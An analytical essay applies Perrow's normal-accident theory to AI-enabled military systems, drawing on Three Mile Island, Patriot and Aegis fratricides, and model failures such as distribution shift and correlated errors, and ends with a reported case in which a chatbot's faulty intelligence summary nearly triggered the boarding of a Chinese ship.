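# Normal accidents in AI-enabled military systems, and telling foreign interference from malfunction

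## Perrow's theory and the terms used here

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, steer vehicles and sort intelligence. When one of these systems does something disastrous, such as firing on friendly troops, the officer in charge has to find out whether the cause was a malfunction or foreign interference. A *malfunction* is a failure that no adversary intended, whether it began in hardware, software, data, design or human error. *Interference* is a deliberate act by a foreign state or its agents that makes a system fail or misbehave. Engineers can repair a malfunction, but interference may be a hostile act by another government. A commander who guesses wrong may leave a dangerous fault in service or start a confrontation over a software bug.

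Some legislators already worry about attacks that pass for accidents. In a letter to US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth on 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) pointed out that the United States could lose its basing or overflight rights in an allied country because of a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident. That gives an adversary a motive to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Gallego cited no case of this happening, and asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility.

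### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of accidental system failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1999; first published in 1984), he argued that the usual engineering remedy of adding warnings and safeguards cannot prevent every serious accident, because complexity makes failures inevitable and each new safeguard adds complexity. In 1986, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown and explosion at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl reactor.

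The theory rests on two properties of systems. The first, *interactive complexity*, means that a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. Any large system has something wrong with it at any given moment, so designers install backups to keep any single fault from mattering much. But two or three small faults can combine, sometimes in a way that disables the backup as well. A thousand parts make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so no test programme can try every combination.

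*Tight coupling* is the absence of slack between parts, so that a failure in one spreads before anyone can intervene. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a set of course notes on Perrow's book, a system is not tightly coupled if events in it unfold slowly compared with the time humans need to think. When events move quickly, operators have to act on a guess. Once the first few readings fit the guess, operators tend to forget that they were guessing, and later readings that contradict it seem mysterious when they should be a warning. Tight coupling thus raises the odds that an intervention will make things worse.

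The two properties also require an organisation to be run in conflicting ways. The people closest to the trouble need freedom to act on their own because nobody can predict the interactions, but somebody at the centre needs control over all the parts because each affects the others so quickly. Perrow saw no easy way to have both. Armed forces face the same choice whenever they decide how much to delegate.

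Perrow used the two properties as the axes of a grid. One axis runs from linear interactions, which follow an expected and visible sequence, to complex ones. The other runs from loose to tight coupling.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A dam | A nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | An assembly line | A university |

A dam can fail fast and kill thousands, but engineers know how it can fail. On an assembly line, a fault is easy to see, and the manager can stop the line while someone fixes it. In a university, departments, budgets and students interact in odd ways, but a bad decision usually takes months to do harm, and people can improvise in the meantime. Of these four, only the nuclear plant combines obscure interactions with too little time to work them out, and Perrow expected normal accidents in that corner of the grid.

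### What makes an accident "normal"

In a *component failure accident*, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence the designers could foresee. In a *normal accident*, which Perrow also called a system accident, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, in a system whose design means such interactions are bound to occur eventually. The classification depends on neither the amount of damage nor the number of failed parts. A dam burst that floods a valley is a component failure accident, while a normal accident may cause only an expensive shutdown. A series of failures is also a component failure accident if the designers had foreseen the sequence.

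An operator's mistake doesn't settle the question either, even though it may start the whole sequence. When investigators blame operators for most of the accidents in an industry, Perrow took that as a symptom of a design that gives operators an impossible task.

In Perrow's theory, a "normal" accident is inevitable over time, but not necessarily frequent. He compared it to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Even a rare accident becomes likely across enough systems and years. Suppose a military runs a hundred systems for twenty years, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident per year. If the risks are constant and independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 per cent. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) extends this reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets, and argues that better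 design, testing and training can reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it. Other researchers dispute that serious accidents are inevitable even in systems of this kind.

A short record without accidents is weak evidence against the theory. By 1979 nuclear power plants had operated for about 500 reactor-years, but fewer than 35 of them came from reactors as large as the one that failed that year at Three Mile Island. Militaries have even less experience with most of their AI-enabled systems, and they change the software often.

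### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down on 28 March 1979. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ranks it as the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, though the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on health. The accident is the main worked example in Perrow's book, and the Ohio University notes follow Perrow in counting four failures, all within the first thirteen seconds.

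The plant had two separate loops of water. The primary loop, under high pressure, carried heat from the reactor core to the secondary loop, where the water turned to steam and drove the turbine. The accident began when the secondary loop's pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water leaked from seals in the loop's water purification equipment and set off a false control signal. The turbine shut down, so the operators knew at once that something had happened.

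Emergency pumps then started, to keep water flowing through the secondary loop. They pumped against closed valves, which maintenance workers had shut two days earlier and not reopened. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running. Two lights on the control panel could have shown that the valves were closed, but a repair tag hung over one of them. The operators took eight minutes to discover the problem.

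With no heat leaving through the secondary loop, temperature and pressure in the primary loop climbed. The reactor automatically dropped its control rods, which stopped the chain reaction, but the radioactive products in the fuel kept giving off heat, as they do for days. A relief valve at the top of the primary system opened to let off the pressure, as designed. It should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant poured out.

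The fourth failure hid the third. A light on the panel told the operators that the relief valve had shut, when all it registered was the electrical command to shut. They believed it. The primary loop stayed open for 140 minutes and lost 32,000 gallons of water, about a third of its capacity. (Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by a local watchdog group, puts the interval at 2 hours and 22 minutes.)

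The operators' actions in those two hours show why Perrow did not want to call this operator error. Pumps had come on to flood the core with the cold water it needed. But the plant had no instrument that measured the water in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a surge tank that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Coolant escaping through the stuck valve passed through that tank and kept its level high, so the core seemed well covered. Standard procedure was to keep the tank from filling, because without the steam cushion a pressure shock could break the pipes. The operators therefore cut back the flow of emergency water. This was the right procedure for the conditions their instruments indicated, and according to the NRC, they did not realise that the plant was losing coolant.

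Part of the fuel overheated, and its metal cladding reacted with the water to release hydrogen. About ten hours into the accident, the hydrogen exploded inside the containment building, producing about half the pressure the building was designed to withstand.

None of the four failures alone would have been enough to cause a serious accident. Three Mile Island Alert argues that the accident would have stayed minor if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had noticed it was open and shut the backup valve, or if they had left the emergency water running. A week after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) identified six failures, a mix of human, design and mechanical ones. In both counts, the failures lay in different parts of the plant and did not share a single cause.

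*Spoofing* means replacing a signal that a system relies on with a false one, and *jamming* means drowning the signal out. False signals can also occur without interference, which bears on the officer's question. At Three Mile Island, the operators acted on a false signal from the relief-valve light for more than two hours.

### What counts as an AI-enabled military system

For the study of accidents, an AI-enabled military system is any military system in which a model trained on data does part of the perceiving, recommending or controlling, together with the network that connects it to everything else. This term is much broader than "autonomous weapon system". The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched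 it on. That definition excludes systems that only recommend targets to a human, but their mistakes can also kill people.

Some of the AI runs on the vehicle itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine on Ukrainian drones. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the radio link and identify targets with onboard vision. Just Security also cites reports that Russia's V2U drone can find, choose and attack a target without an operator, but CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded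 complete autonomy of this kind and that the V2U comes closest.

Other AI is part of the software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. The American example is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon made a formal programme of record in March 2026. Ukraine's Delta takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data, electronic-warfare data, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Ukraine fields about 400 types of drone, and CSIS argues that nobody could manage them without a common software layer like this. For Perrow's theory, this software is the most interesting part of the system because a fault in one component can spread through it to many others.

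Language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can summarise reports or draft plans, also belong in the category. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". An error in a model's summary of intercepted messages can affect later steps in the *kill chain*, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, even though the analyst relying on that summary may never touch a weapon. Just Security notes that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after aiming and firing.

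### "Failure" in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense wrote Directive 3000.09 partly to reduce failures that lead to *unintended engagements*, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to hit. *Fratricide*, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, is one example. The directive's glossary defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Because the definition includes "perceived" loss, a system that works correctly still counts as failing if its operators believe it has lost some function.

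The directive then lists possible causes in a single sentence, without separating hostile acts from other failures. Several can occur without an enemy, such as human error, malfunctions, mistakes in the software code and poor interaction between human and machine. Others are hostile, including cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. A couple could be either, because communications can degrade through bad weather or jamming, and an enemy may have arranged the "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" that end the list. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the department carried the list over from the 2012 version of the directive.

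So an officer who reports a "failure" in the directive's sense has not said whether anyone caused it. This definition is sensible for people who design and test weapons. Scharre likewise treats failure as a loss of effective control, whether from hacking, a software bug or a change in the environment, because a weapon that is attacking the wrong people has to be stopped in any case. Elsewhere the directive addresses hostile action through requirements such as protection against tampering and tests against adversaries who adapt, but it contains no procedure for deciding after an incident which kind of cause was at work. It also excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so a language model that misleads an intelligence analyst would normally fall outside it.

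The directive's wording may change. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, but there had been no news reports of a new text by early December. The memorandum does not require the causes to be separated. Its definition of "AI incident response" covers both intentional and unintentional degradation, including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks.

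## Accidents in automated weapons without enemy interference

The best-documented accidents with automated weapons involve air defence systems that follow rules written by engineers, not models trained on data. The parts of these systems already interact in ways that are hard to see, crews have very little time to think, and decades of failures are on the public record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. Investigators of all three shootdowns looked for the cause in friendly equipment, procedures and crews.

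### The Tornado

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its mission in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

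At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked for a friendly identification signal, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

The British board of inquiry first considered why Patriot had classified the Tornado as a hostile missile (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The board thought the criteria should have reflected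 the weapons Iraq was known to have.

A reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment would have prevented the mistake. A ground station or another aircraft sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's IFF automatically answers with the right code. The Tornado's equipment had passed a ground check, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. Aircrew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but this crew didn't know they needed to use it.

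The battery's crew could interrogate aircraft only in the encrypted Mode 4, because they had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board suspected that they lacked the codes because of the missing equipment. Without it, they also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

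The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Scharre calls a human who must authorise each engagement a natural fail-safe, but that depends on the human having information the machine lacks, and nearly everything this crew knew came from the system that had made the mistake.

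### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how they tried to add one. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or forgot in the rush, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

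Commanders had changed the meaning of an ordinary order without making sure that everyone understood the change. The new safeguard depended on the director remembering which mode the batteries were in. Still, it would be unfair to say the safeguard caused the accident, since a battery with its launchers ready would presumably have fired at the false track even sooner.

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, meaning unwanted radio energy, with no enemy involved. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks".

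The PAC-3 interceptor has its own seeker, which begins to look for the target as the interceptor gets close. Hawley thinks an interceptor aimed at a phantom missile hit a real jet because its seeker found no ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. This is plausible, though it is one expert's reconstruction. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed in the Patriot incidents. According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), the military took more than 20 months to release its report because the head of US Central Command had asked for a review of the findings.

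An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war.

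### Two million chances to fail

Hawley counts two fratricides in 11 Patriot engagements; the other nine were against Iraqi missiles. Ding gets three out of 12 by including an incident on 25 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery. Both counts suggest a very high error rate.

The Defense Science Board reported 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But because there were only nine enemy missiles to find, even a tiny error rate matters. If Patriot mistook one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would produce about as many false targets as real ones.

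Small risks add up over encounters just as they do over systems and years. If each of *n* independent encounters has a chance *p* of failure, the chance that none fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a system fails on average once in a million encounters and has two million of them, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999999^2,000,000, or again about 86 per cent, and the chance of two or more is about 59 per cent. To bring the chance of even one failure below 1 per cent, engineers would need a failure rate of about one in 200 million, which they could not confirm without hundreds of millions of trials.

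These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows Patriot's failure rate. Real encounters are also not independent. The Tornado's IFF may have been broken throughout its flight, in which case every Patriot battery that interrogated it would have encountered the same fault. Failures therefore cluster on a few flights. This makes the overall chance of an accident lower than the formula suggests, but those flights remain in danger until they land. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors as well as repairs to Mode 4, so that pilots' safety would not depend on one signal.

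### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without checking it. The Army had partly trained Patriot crews to do this. The system's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s built to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to confuse one object with another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but they needed it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control. Its apparent success made the Army complacent. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in that war, but the Army went on to cut training and staff its crews with less experienced people.

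Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. By then a general was asking Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts anyone can do this reliably. People are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, and he argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the policy on human control. The Army has since taught operators to question the system's classifications, but has not made their training much longer.

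Teaching crews to distrust the machine would not be enough, because they can also misread a system that is working correctly. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them as an attacking aircraft would. Ding points out that the display gave an aircraft's altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to work out the change during combat by subtracting readings taken at different times. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator during development.

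### USS *Gettysburg*

Thirty-six years later, the crew of another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. The group had just carried out its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen and had spent hours fending off their drones and cruise missiles. As two F/A-18F jets came in to land on the carrier, the *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook them for cruise missiles and fired at both.

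The two people in the leading jet ejected and survived. The second crew held off ejecting and tried to outrun the missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

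The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. Two systems should have identified the jets: IFF, by then in a newer version called Mode 5, and Link 16, a datalink through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), the ship's log shows an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the preceding week, when there should have been none. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) lists several other problems that occurred together as the jets returned.

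| What went wrong | Known beforehand? | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 kept dropping out, including for about three hours that evening | Yes, the crew had reported problems | Air Force Times, Shukla |
| IFF failed repeatedly, including five times in the last five hours | Yes, to some of the crew, but the operators on duty didn't know it was down and the strike group's command was unaware | The War Zone, Shukla |
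| The system for sharing radar data between ships and aircraft had faults | Yes, when the ship deployed | Shukla |
| The IFF software problem affected other ships too | Apparently not its full extent | The War Zone |
| The cruiser had spent only 7 of the past 45 days with the group, and a ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two | Yes | The Aviationist |
| The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and its crew had only a couple of briefing slides | Yes | The Aviationist, Shukla |
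| A helicopter landing reduced the ship's radar coverage | Yes, a routine restriction | The War Zone |
| The watch was changing over in the ship's combat centre | Yes, routine | The Aviationist |
| The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft malfunctioned | No sign that it was | The Aviationist |
| The crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed | No | Air Force Times |

Most of these problems were known to someone, but nobody had considered them together. When he signed off on the investigation, the fleet commander wrote that he had failed "to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group.

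The investigators mostly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This was a less obvious form of automation bias. The crew wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working, so when the screen labelled the jets "unknown", the absence of a friendly signal looked like evidence of an enemy.

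The carrier group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior forbids it. Shukla puts the gap between the two launches at about 40 seconds. Task & Purpose reports that investigators found the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, but the officer on watch took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire. A veto is a weak safeguard when the superior needs several times longer to understand the situation than the weapon needs to fire.

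In its press summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the shootdown to a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" and cohesion, and did not mention faulty equipment. Yet a senior officer told reporters that the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

The *Gettysburg*'s log records eleven IFF faults a day, so one more caused by enemy interference would not stand out from the malfunctions.

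### Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow's main opponents study what they call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Their best military examples are the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. These researchers attribute this safety record to habits such as deferring to whoever knows most and studying small failures before they become large ones. They also dispute Perrow's claim that an organisation can't be both centralised and decentralised, because authority in these crews moves up or down as the situation demands.

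The *Gettysburg* incident provides some good evidence for this school. A crew that reported its IFF faults and had trained properly with the carrier might well have held fire. But the ship belonged to the same navy from which the school drew its model organisations. Ding notes that in many of the operations these researchers studied, such as flying from a carrier outside combat, safety was protected from competing goals. In the Red Sea, a crew that waited to be certain of a target could have let a real missile through.

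The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-misses with American nuclear weapons. The organisation guarding these weapons had as much reason as any to be highly reliable, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. Officials had reasons to play these down, and so learned little from them. One hazard came from a safeguard the Air Force had added, a bomber that circled near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to confirm whether the base was still there if communications failed. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. High-reliability theorists can answer that no nuclear weapon ever went off by accident, but the two sides disagree about how much of that was luck.

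Ding thinks both schools start their analysis too late, once a system is already in service. He blames the "waterfall" method of procurement, in which contractors settle the requirements, then design, build and test the software in sequence. Soldiers first try the software near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. This produces confusing displays and leaves known hazards in place. His cases include the *Vincennes*, the Patriot fratricides and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. He also observes that official inquiries rarely examine the contractor. The 153-page report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

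Ding's strongest example is a Patriot failure in which the system did not fire at all. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles accurately. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they assumed nobody would run the computer that long. Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, because engineers understood the cause and had a fix. He also doubts that a better Army culture would have prevented it.

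He is right on the first point, because Dhahran was a component failure accident, with one fault and a foreseeable result. That doesn't refute Perrow, who never claimed that every accident in a complex system is a normal accident. The second point is more doubtful. Regular restarts would have kept the error small, and high-reliability researchers recommend the kind of communication needed to get a warning about restarts from the engineers to the soldiers.

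The evidence from the 2003 shootdowns is more evenly split between the two theories. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. This supports Ding's theory, at least for the Tornado. He accepts that Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, because the ghost tracks were hard to predict, and so was their combination with a new standby rule and a misunderstood order. The two theories conflict only partly, because bad procurement is one way militaries end up with complex, tightly coupled systems.

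Some critics object that Perrow's theory is hard to test. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, for example, has argued that its central concepts are poorly defined. Without an agreed measure of complexity or coupling, an analyst can label a system complex and tightly coupled after it fails, and can explain a long safe record by saying that the accident hasn't happened yet. The high-reliability school is open to a similar objection, since its proponents can stop calling an organisation reliable once it has a serious accident.

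A normal accident requires an interaction that nobody anticipated, so one partial test is what people knew beforehand. The *Gettysburg* case meets this test only in part. People could easily have foreseen that a ship with an unreliable IFF and datalink might mistake a friend for an enemy, and the investigators concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. But the cruiser had sailed with many of these faults for weeks without shooting at anyone, and no one could have predicted that a helicopter landing, a change of watch and a radar fault on another aircraft would coincide with the return of two jets. The record supports Perrow's claim that such combinations will keep occurring. It gives much less support to the idea that militaries could have done nothing about them, because so many of the individual faults had already been logged.

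## What AI components add to complexity and coupling

After the Tornado shootdown, the British board could explain Patriot's mistake by looking up the classification criteria that engineers had written. Investigators have much less to look up when a system uses a model trained on data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do with an input unlike any of the examples, so using a model in a weapon or a headquarters adds to interactive complexity. Coupling also tightens when the model works faster than people can follow, or when its output goes straight into other software.

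### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the conditions in which people use the model. It causes failures because training rewards any pattern that separates the examples, including patterns a person would ignore. Suppose all the training photographs with tanks show sand, and none of the others do. A model can classify every photograph correctly by recognising tanks, sand or some mixture of the two, and its designers may not find out which until they use it on a photograph of a tank in snow.

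The US Air Force encountered this with an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in a talk that Defense One reported in December 2021. The program had learned from images of a single missile seen at an angle. The Air Force then gave it images from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The false confidence is arguably worse than the error rate, because an operator who saw a low score would know to look again.

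Ordinary tests give little warning of failures on unfamiliar data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, trained a model to spot tumours in microscope slides. It was about 93 per cent accurate on new slides from the hospitals in its training data but about 70 per cent accurate on slides from a different hospital. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting points. The models did equally well on standard tests but performed differently on unfamiliar data, so the test scores could not show which models would do well there.

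Newer models learn from far more varied data and handle many of the changes that made earlier models fail. But armed forces face a harder problem than hospitals do, because they have few images that resemble future wars, and their opponents repaint, hide and replace equipment.

A failure of this kind also leaves no broken part. The hardware works, the program runs as built, and the log contains a normal classification with a high score.

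### One model in many machines

Backups work because two units seldom fail together. If each has a chance *p* of failing at a task and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is *p*². A *common-mode failure*, the simultaneous failure of several units from one shared cause, such as the same flawed model, breaks that assumption. Reliability engineers allow for it with a number β, the share of one unit's failures whose cause also disables the other. The chance that both fail is then roughly

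β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If each unit fails on 1 per cent of tasks (*p* = 0.01) and the failures have no shared causes, both units fail on the same task about once in 10,000 tasks. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), both fail about once in 925 tasks, which is about eleven times as often. If all the failures have a shared cause (β = 1), both units always fail together and the backup doesn't reduce the failure rate.

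Drones that carry the same model rarely receive identical inputs, so β will usually be below 1. But they share the weather, the terrain and any new enemy camouflage, and if the model performs poorly against any of these, it will do so in every drone at once.

Buying models from several suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered incorrectly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

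Software updates are another shared cause of failure. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, too late for the machines that had already loaded it. The fault was an ordinary programming error and did not involve a trained model, but a new version of a targeting model could reach a fleet in the same way. A repair could too, which is an advantage of a shared model. Tampering with the shared model would also make the whole fleet fail together, so a simultaneous failure is not enough to distinguish interference from malfunction.

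### Machine speed

The slack in a system is mostly spare time, which automation uses up. The best-documented example comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. According to the two US market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed.

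Each program worked as intended, and the trouble came from how they interacted. A five-second pause was enough to break the loop. Scharre has warned of a "flash war" in which opposing autonomous systems react to each other in a similar way, and there is no exchange that can impose a pause on two armed forces.

A rule that a human must approve each strike may not restore the slack. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, in which six Israeli intelligence officers described a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of them said that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, a third of the time the Patriot crew had for the Tornado, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently. If the officer's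 account is accurate, humans approved the targets without enough time to find a mistake.

### Outputs that become inputs

Most classifiers calculate a score for each possible answer. The next program or officer usually needs a single answer, so somebody sets a threshold and only the answer is passed on. A vehicle that is 55 per cent likely to be a missile launcher becomes "launcher" on a map, where it looks the same as one that is 99 per cent likely. In Abraham's account, Lavender rated people from 1 to 100, and those above a chosen cut-off became targets. Another program then used their names, regardless of rating, to track them to their homes.

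Errors also accumulate from step to step. If each of five steps in a chain is right 95 per cent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). A reader who sees only the last step may still assume the answer is 95 per cent reliable.

Language models make the loss of uncertainty harder to notice because they often provide no confidence score and can state a guess as fluently as a fact. Summarising or reformatting can also drop a "possibly" from the original. If two later reports repeat the claim, readers may treat them as independent confirmation even though both rely on the same output.

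### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because an error had travelled along such a chain. CNN broke the story on 18 September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report, circulated across the military, that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

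The chain began when an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. As Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI rewrite the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, where the chatbot's conclusion apparently passed for conventional analysis.

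The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the operation was to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but this seems to be a misreading. The passages of CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) credit "officials" and mention the analyst only as the report's author.

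Almost all of this rests on four anonymous sources, and not all four vouch for every detail.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | All four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
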